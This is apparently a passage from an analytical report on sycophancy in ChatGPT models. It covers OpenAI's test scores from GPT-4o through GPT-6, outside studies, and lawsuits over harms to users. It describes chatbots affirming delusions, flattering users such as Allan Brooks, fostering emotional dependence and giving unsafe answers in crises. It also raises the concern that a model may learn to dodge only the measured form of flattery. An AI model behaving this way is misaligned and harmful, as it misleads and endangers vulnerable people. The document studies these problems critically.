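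OpenAI scores a model by the share of its answers in such conversations that pass. An answer fails if it breaks the company's policy, for instance by affirming the delusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in his review *GPT 5.5* that this rule does not measure whether an answer helps or harms the user. Willison complained that OpenAI discloses very little about what the tests contain beyond the category names. Experts don't always agree on the right answer; clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

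### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o

By August 2025, OpenAI had the sycophancy test it had lacked in April. According to its safety report on GPT-5, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company also scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training to discourage flattery.

On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. The fast GPT-5 model that answered most questions in ChatGPT scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040. OpenAI does not explain the scale, so a score of 0.145 does not necessarily mean that 14.5 percent of answers were sycophantic.

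OpenAI also sampled answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. The company called these measurements preliminary and gave only the relative change, so the rate among free users could have fallen from 10 percent of answers to about 3 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

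In the system card's comparison, the most recent version of GPT-4o, which was in use that summer, was still considerably more sycophantic than its replacement. The card has no score for HH or GG, so the comparison can't show how much the April rollback helped.

Using sycophancy scores as a reward in training makes GPT-5's test results harder to interpret. If OpenAI scored answers the same way in training and in testing, the model may partly have learned to avoid only what that method scores as flattery. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same method for both. Its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in April had raised a similar problem.

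Surge AI, which sells training data and human evaluations to AI laboratories, paid 490 people to compare the chat versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations, without telling them which model was which. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on personal subjects, such as asking for sensitive life advice or venting. They flagged GPT-4o for sycophancy 9 percent of the time and GPT-5 2 percent of the time, a fall of 78 percent, close to OpenAI's figures.

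In one conversation, a user was frustrated about having no success in dating. GPT-4o briefly suggested looking for a pattern but mostly offered reassurance, telling the user not to let doubt turn into self-criticism. GPT-5 recommended working on self-awareness and asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator preferred GPT-5 because it was kind and also suggested something to change.

Overall, however, evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 percent, with 9 percent ties. Surge AI calls this a "clear preference", but the standard error of the difference is

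√((0.48 + 0.43 − 0.05²) / 850) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. A gap of 5 points is only about one and a half times as large, so it could easily be due to chance. The more secure finding is that GPT-5's large reduction in flattery did not make it the clear favorite. A company that chose between these models by side-by-side preferences alone would have had no reason to pick the less sycophantic one.

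The same evaluators found that GPT-5 was better at keeping a conversation going. GPT-4o often ended its answers without a follow-up question, and some people felt it was trying to get rid of them. GPT-5 often closed with a formulaic offer of more help, such as drafting a note to a friend. These offers may be useful, but they also invite another message, so a model that flatters less may still encourage people to keep talking.

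OpenAI trained GPT-5's router on signals that included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and measured correctness. User approval could therefore still affect which model answered a question, even though OpenAI now penalized flattery in the models.

None of these results shows how ChatGPT compares with its rivals. Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations, the same figure that Surge AI reported for GPT-4o, but the two studies used different conversations and criteria, so the figures can't be compared directly. OpenAI's reports on mental health and emotional reliance compare its models only with its own earlier ones. A fair comparison would require giving both companies' 2026 models the same conversations and having the same judges score the replies.

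### The October 2025 update

GPT-5 had a low sycophancy score but did not reliably handle delusions well. OpenAI said the model gave poor answers in mental-health emergencies over 25 percent less often than GPT-4o. But when the company later tested the August version of GPT-5 on a new set of difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania, only 27 percent of the answers met its standards.

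OpenAI updated the model on October 3 after working with more than 170 clinicians. On October 27 it announced that answers falling short of its standards on mental health had become 65 percent less common in live traffic. This figure compares the update with the August version of GPT-5. For a direct comparison with GPT-4o, OpenAI had clinicians judge more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations:

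| Subject | Fall in non-compliant answers in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Compliance on automated test, August to October | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65 percent | 27 to 92 percent | 39 percent |
| Emotional reliance | About 80 percent | 50 to 97 percent | 42 percent |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65 percent | 77 to 91 percent | 52 percent |

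The automated results probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models had handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 10 percent of prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts that the older model failed. The older model will score 0 on that set and the newer one about 90 percent. Some of the measured improvement is surely real, since results from live traffic and clinicians' judgments also improved. The clinicians' figures are the best guide to the change since GPT-4o, and they show a much smaller improvement.

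Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that two outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, director of the Stanford lab involved, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems. It also gave advice suited to a particular condition, rather than a generic recommendation to call a crisis hotline. But it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

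The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its loneliness research also simulated mental-health crises and found that GPT-5 had improved significantly. The model still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. A good answer might be to use ChatGPT less, which is awkward for a company that wants people to return, but the test doesn't show that commercial pressure caused the poor responses.

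### Whether newer models lost their empathy

The users who protested GPT-4o's removal often described its successors as cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this complaint on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot. The researchers ran each conversation five times with each model, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 answers from 1 to 10:

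| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting when someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that the researchers thought should come from a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o for safe advice.

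The study did not score sycophancy directly. Its closest test was a conversation in which a user tried to get unsafe medical advice through guilt and emotional pressure. GPT-4o resisted best, averaging 7.58 for safe advice, compared with 6.46 for GPT-5-mini and 5.84 for o4-mini. Each average comes from only five runs, but the result is a reason to doubt that newer models better withstand every kind of pressure.

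Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misjudged what they had lost. This goes too far, because the study may not have included the model those users missed. The paper lists the model it tested only as GPT-4o, accessed through OpenAI's API. If the tests were run after mid-February 2026, the newest version available predated the 2025 personality updates. GPT-5-mini was also not the main model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

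All three models had a system prompt that told them to be warm, which could have hidden differences in their usual manner. The judge gave nearly every answer a high score for empathy, so it may also have missed differences that a person would notice. The researchers did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, and the first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool.

The paper suggests that people loved GPT-4o because its answers varied more and its best moments were memorable. But its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either. The paper argues that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini. That may be true, but no users took part in the study, so this explanation is a guess.

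### The return of warmth

OpenAI began to make GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, soon after the complaints. A thread on its forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, reproduces the announcement. The company promised small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality, but the announcement included no scores. The user who started the thread complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before. One such phrase does little harm, but the praise is unearned if the model gives it regardless of the question.

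On October 14, Altman wrote in a post that HODL FM reproduced that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. OpenAI had now been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", he wrote, and planned to relax the restrictions. By late November, users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

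GPT-5.1 followed on November 12. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the Instant model, which succeeded the fast GPT-5 model, as more conversational. It did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on both mental health and emotional reliance. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for GPT-5.2 Instant. In this table, a score of 1 would mean that no answer broke the company's policy:

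| Version | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 15, 2025 | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 3, 2025 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 0.995 | 0.938 |

In November, the failure rate about doubled on mental health, from 5.6 to 11.7 percent, and about quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer bad answers. GPT-5.1 Instant still performed much better than the August version.

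Early measurements in live traffic suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly better than the October version on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had little confidence in either result. Bad answers are so rare in ordinary use that a small A/B test can miss a real change.

Scores from different reports are also hard to compare. OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 0.507 for emotional reliance in October, but gave the same version 0.688 in November. The company had warned that the tests might change. The difference between the two scores is much larger than the decline from the October version to GPT-5.1.

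The November results fit the concern that a warmer model encourages dependence, but warmth may not have been the cause. OpenAI also changed other things in GPT-5.1, such as how well it followed instructions. The October version was also unusually hard to match, since OpenAI had just trained it to handle these kinds of conversations.

GPT-5.2 is better evidence that a company can make a model warm without making it worse at handling delusions. OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5.2 Instant got a nearly perfect mental-health score, though its emotional-reliance score did not recover. Reliance may be harder to separate from warmth, because people can become attached to a kind chatbot even if it never tells them anything false.

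In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which had fewer caveats and conversational dead ends, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). The company introduced tests with simulated users for this launch and ran them on its two predecessors as well:

| Version | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.832 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.000 | 0.952 |
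| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.985 | 0.992 |

GPT-5.3 Instant did best on emotional reliance and still did well on mental health, but VentureBeat reported that it did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm during live trials and said it would investigate the difference.

OpenAI ran the same kinds of tests on GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6. Mowshowitz saw no improvement in GPT-5.5 on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra, the company's new flagship, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three. Astra also did better on emotional reliance in a separate test for users under 18.

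By contrast, GPT-6 Luna's mental-health score fell with the October 2026 update, which was meant to reduce flattery. Reducing flattery therefore doesn't guarantee better answers to people in distress, and the two need to be tested separately.

Results for the released models suggest that warmth and sycophancy can be separated at least in part. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warm made it less accurate, but they did not add a reward for resisting flattery, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The main gap in the evidence is ordinary flattery. OpenAI's reports give no sycophancy scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so outsiders can't tell from them whether those models praised bad work more than GPT-5 did. The scores they do give are for each model as a whole, so people who choose the "friendly" personality can't see whether it agrees with them more readily than "candid" does.

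### Why long conversations are harder to test

Single-message tests are easy to run and repeat, but people in trouble often talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI acknowledged after GPT-5's release that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. By October it estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide.

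OpenAI's standard mental-health tests use long conversations but score only the model's last answer. OpenAI often includes bad answers from older models earlier in the conversation. This is a good test of whether a new model can correct a conversation that has gone wrong, but it cannot show whether the new model would have let it go wrong in the first place.

The tests with simulated users are better suited to that question. Another program plays the user and responds to what the model says, so that one bad answer can lead to others. In the Astra report, the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. A high score of this kind can still allow for many conversations with at least one bad answer. If GPT-5.3 Instant's mental-health score of 0.985 has the same meaning, and if failures occur independently, the chance that 20 answers in a row all comply is

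0.985²⁰ ≈ 0.74

About one conversation in four would then contain a violation. But failures probably cluster, because a model that has endorsed a delusion once is more likely to do so again. Fewer conversations would then contain violations, but those that did would contain repeated ones, and these are the conversations most likely to hurt someone. The simulated users are also designed to be difficult, so neither figure applies to ordinary use.

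Keeman and Keeman show that a model's average score can hide weak answers within a conversation. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 out of 10 for detecting the crisis, but scored only 3.6 in its second and third answers. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. In another conversation, a lonely retiree grew dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score started at 10 because there was no crisis to detect, then fell to 4 by the eighth answer, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10. A test that stopped after one message would have rated the two models equally.

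Even these conversations followed a script, so the user's next message was the same whatever the model had just said. Flattery can do more damage when it changes what the user says next, for example when praise for a strange idea encourages someone to propose a stranger one. The conversations were also only ten messages long, which left little room for that to happen, while some people in the study of delusional chat logs had exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

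## What the lawsuits allege about engagement and what they have shown

Some people who talked to GPT-4o for months, and the families of some who died, have sued OpenAI. Many allege that the company designed the model to keep users talking. Lawsuits may produce useful evidence because a court can order a company to hand over internal records that reporters and researchers can't get. But a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives only one side's account. Much of what the plaintiffs allege about OpenAI's decisions is "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but don't know it first-hand.

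### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide on April 11 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (Godoy, 2025) reports their claim that OpenAI launched GPT-4o knowing that its memory, imitation of empathy and sycophantic validation would endanger vulnerable users without safeguards.

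That autumn, their lawyers at Edelson PC expanded the argument in *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint*. They allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency", and they cite changes in the company's rules as evidence. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In the first Model Spec, published five days before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, the company told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users raised mental-health problems.

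The lawyers argue that OpenAI made this change to increase engagement, but they quote no internal document that gives the company's reason. The same passage of the Spec told the model to encourage people to seek support and to offer crisis resources. OpenAI may have thought that abruptly ending a conversation with someone in distress was dangerous. The lawyers also read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they quote is narrower.

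Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. His parents' lawyers link the increase to a February 2025 revision of the Spec. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because a teenager in growing distress may turn to a chatbot more often regardless of its rules. The revision also does not show that the model itself changed that month.

Adam died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing HH, the April update, so it cannot have affected him. The lawyers still quote OpenAI's admission, from its post about that update, that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Adam used ChatGPT for about two weeks after OpenAI released GG, which Altman also considered too sycophantic. But most of his conversations came before either update, so the case is mainly about how OpenAI had designed GPT-4o since 2024.

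### The other private suits

Seven more suits followed in California on November 6, 2025. Four concerned deaths, according to a court motion summarized in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported that the plaintiffs argued OpenAI had released GPT-4o without making it safe enough, and that they wanted the chatbot to end conversations about self-harm and alert emergency contacts.

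Later complaints made the claim about engagement more bluntly. An anonymous woman whose former partner had stalked her sued in April 2026, and her *Complaint* (2026) begins, "OpenAI designed GPT-4o to never say no." In June, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleged that OpenAI built the model "to keep users talking, foster emotional dependency" and make itself irreplaceable. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains almost the same sentence. The repetition reflects shared lawyers and legal theory, so it is not additional evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

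In February 2026, the San Francisco court coordinated the California cases under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve cases. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes one suit as joined with "a dozen other cases", which would make thirteen. Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share, but it does not decide whether any allegations are true.

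A federal ruling on April 13, 2026, was also procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss his estate's suit because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, reasoning that whether ChatGPT contributed to the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it contributed to the son's.

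### Florida and the eight states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint, *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), describes a commercial motive in more detail than the Raines did. The state alleges that flattery draws people into longer conversations, which give OpenAI more training data, lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions, and raise the company's market value.

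The most relevant example is Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a great mathematical discovery. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 percent. The case shows how flattery can lead to a sale, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to sell subscriptions. Brooks may simply have reached the limits of the free plan.

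Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is poor evidence of sycophancy unless we know how often "no" would have been the right answer.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The suits are therefore not eight independent investigations. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accused OpenAI of engineering ChatGPT "to maximize compulsive use among minors" and training it to agree with users.

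The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled people, especially parents, about how safe ChatGPT was. They could win on this point without proving anything about reward signals or retention. Under Florida law, for example, a practice can be unfair if it is "substantially injurious to consumers", whatever the company's motive. A victory might therefore reveal little about why GPT-4o flattered people.

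Florida and the Raines also allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to one week so that it could launch before a Google event, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The staff's requests for more time concerned the May 2024 launch and were separate from the Model Behavior team's objection to HH almost a year later. The complaints do not show that anyone warned about flattery in 2024.

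### Where the claims about engagement come from

The Raines sued before The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal published their investigations, so their lawyers had to infer OpenAI's motive from ChatGPT's features, its written rules and Adam's conversations. The design and launch sections of their amended complaint contain no A/B test results, retention targets or reward weights. Florida sued about six months after both investigations, but the section of its complaint on flattery and profit relies on other journalism and contains no such figures either.

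| Claim | Main source | New from the lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| HH brought more users back daily, and OpenAI launched it despite its testers' objection | Employees who spoke to the Times | No |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices and tracked its effect on daily use | People who worked on the model and spoke to the Journal | No |
| OpenAI aimed to raise daily active users by 5 percent in late 2025 | An internal memo reported by the Times | No |
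| Altman overruled staff who wanted more safety testing in 2024 | Press reports, repeated in the complaints | No |
| OpenAI told the model not to quit conversations about mental health | The published Model Spec | No |
| GPT-4o validated particular users and encouraged them to keep talking | Chat logs that plaintiffs provided | Yes, in several cases |

The chat logs are the most valuable new evidence because they show what the model wrote to people in crisis, which average test scores can't. But they don't show why OpenAI trained the model that way, and lawyers choose which passages to quote.

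A trial can bring out internal records. In the spring of 2026, the jury in Elon Musk's unsuccessful suit over OpenAI's abandonment of its nonprofit structure saw emails, text messages and diary entries. Florida's complaint quotes one of the diary entries, from 2017, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" The entry suggests an early interest in money, but he wrote it seven years before GPT-4o. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the judge did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. The newspaper's account of the evidence does not mention how OpenAI trained ChatGPT's personality.

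### OpenAI's answers

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company blamed his misuse of the product and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That does not rule out his parents' account, because ChatGPT could have recommended help often and still given dangerous answers at other times. Their lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT in its conversations with him.

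OpenAI has also described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service" rather than a product, according to National Law Review. Strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, traditionally doesn't apply to services. The Raines also accuse OpenAI of negligence, and that claim may survive even if the court accepts OpenAI's description.

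Altman denied the accusation about engagement in October 2025. Announcing that ChatGPT would be able to behave more like GPT-4o, he wrote that it would act like a friend only if the user wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing". The Raines' lawyers reproduce the post as evidence that OpenAI still put engagement first. Altman's denial is hard to accept at face value, since Turley sent his staff the goal for daily active users that same month.

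OpenAI's public statements mostly concern the safeguards it has added. In response to an investigation by several states, it said that ChatGPT now directs people in difficult situations to "real-world resources and trusted human contacts" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It also cited parental controls and a system that estimates users' ages. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* noted that all the incidents in the eight states' complaints may have happened before then. But Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

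Later safeguards are relevant to whether ChatGPT is dangerous now and whether courts should order further changes, but they are not a defense of the model people used in 2024 and 2025. Plaintiffs can even argue that the safeguards are evidence that OpenAI could have built a safer product earlier.

### What a plaintiff must prove

California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in a foreseeable way. It fails the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Neither test depends on the company's motive, so a jury could find GPT-4o defective even if it believed that OpenAI had made an honest mistake in training it.

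Motive matters more for punitive damages, which a court can add to punish a company. The Raines seek them, alleging that OpenAI consciously disregarded young users' safety. Evidence that managers accepted a known danger to raise daily use would greatly strengthen their claim.

A plaintiff must also show that the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but the plaintiff has to persuade the jury that the claim is more likely true than not. Statistics alone may not be enough, even if a flattering model is clearly more dangerous. Suppose that 15 of every 100,000 vulnerable users come to serious harm with a flattering model, compared with 10 with a candid one, and that the flattering model protects nobody whom the candid one would have harmed. The chance that flattery made the difference for any one of the 15 is then

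(15 − 10) / 15 ≈ 33 percent

With these invented figures, flattery raises the risk by half but probably did not cause the harm in a randomly chosen case. The chance that it did would exceed 50 percent only if flattery more than doubled the risk. Nobody has published the real rates, so plaintiffs depend on the details of each case, such as whether a person in the chat log gave up a plan to get help after reading replies that discouraged it.

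To prove that engagement was to blame, a plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI made a particular choice in order to increase use, that this choice made the model more validating, and that the validation contributed to the harm. A case could succeed without evidence of OpenAI's reasons, or fail on causation even if that evidence were strong.

### Settlements and internal records

A settlement would not answer these questions either, because a company may pay even when it expects to win. If OpenAI thought it had a 20 percent chance of losing $100 million, and a trial would cost it $10 million, it could save money by settling for anything under

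0.20 × $100 million + $10 million = $30 million

A defendant might pay more to settle if that keeps embarrassing records private. Plaintiffs also have reasons to settle, including the risk of getting nothing. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a Florida mother's suit against Character Technologies, which runs another chatbot service, survived an early attempt to dismiss it, but the parties settled before the court decided whether the design was defective.

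In mid-October 2026, Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that no court had established the states' allegations. Later that autumn, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families in the coordinated cases were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Records of how OpenAI weighted users' choices when it first trained GPT-4o may be more useful in these cases than records about the HH update, because they could matter to everyone who used the model, including Adam Raine. HH's A/B results matter mainly to plaintiffs who were using ChatGPT in late April 2025.
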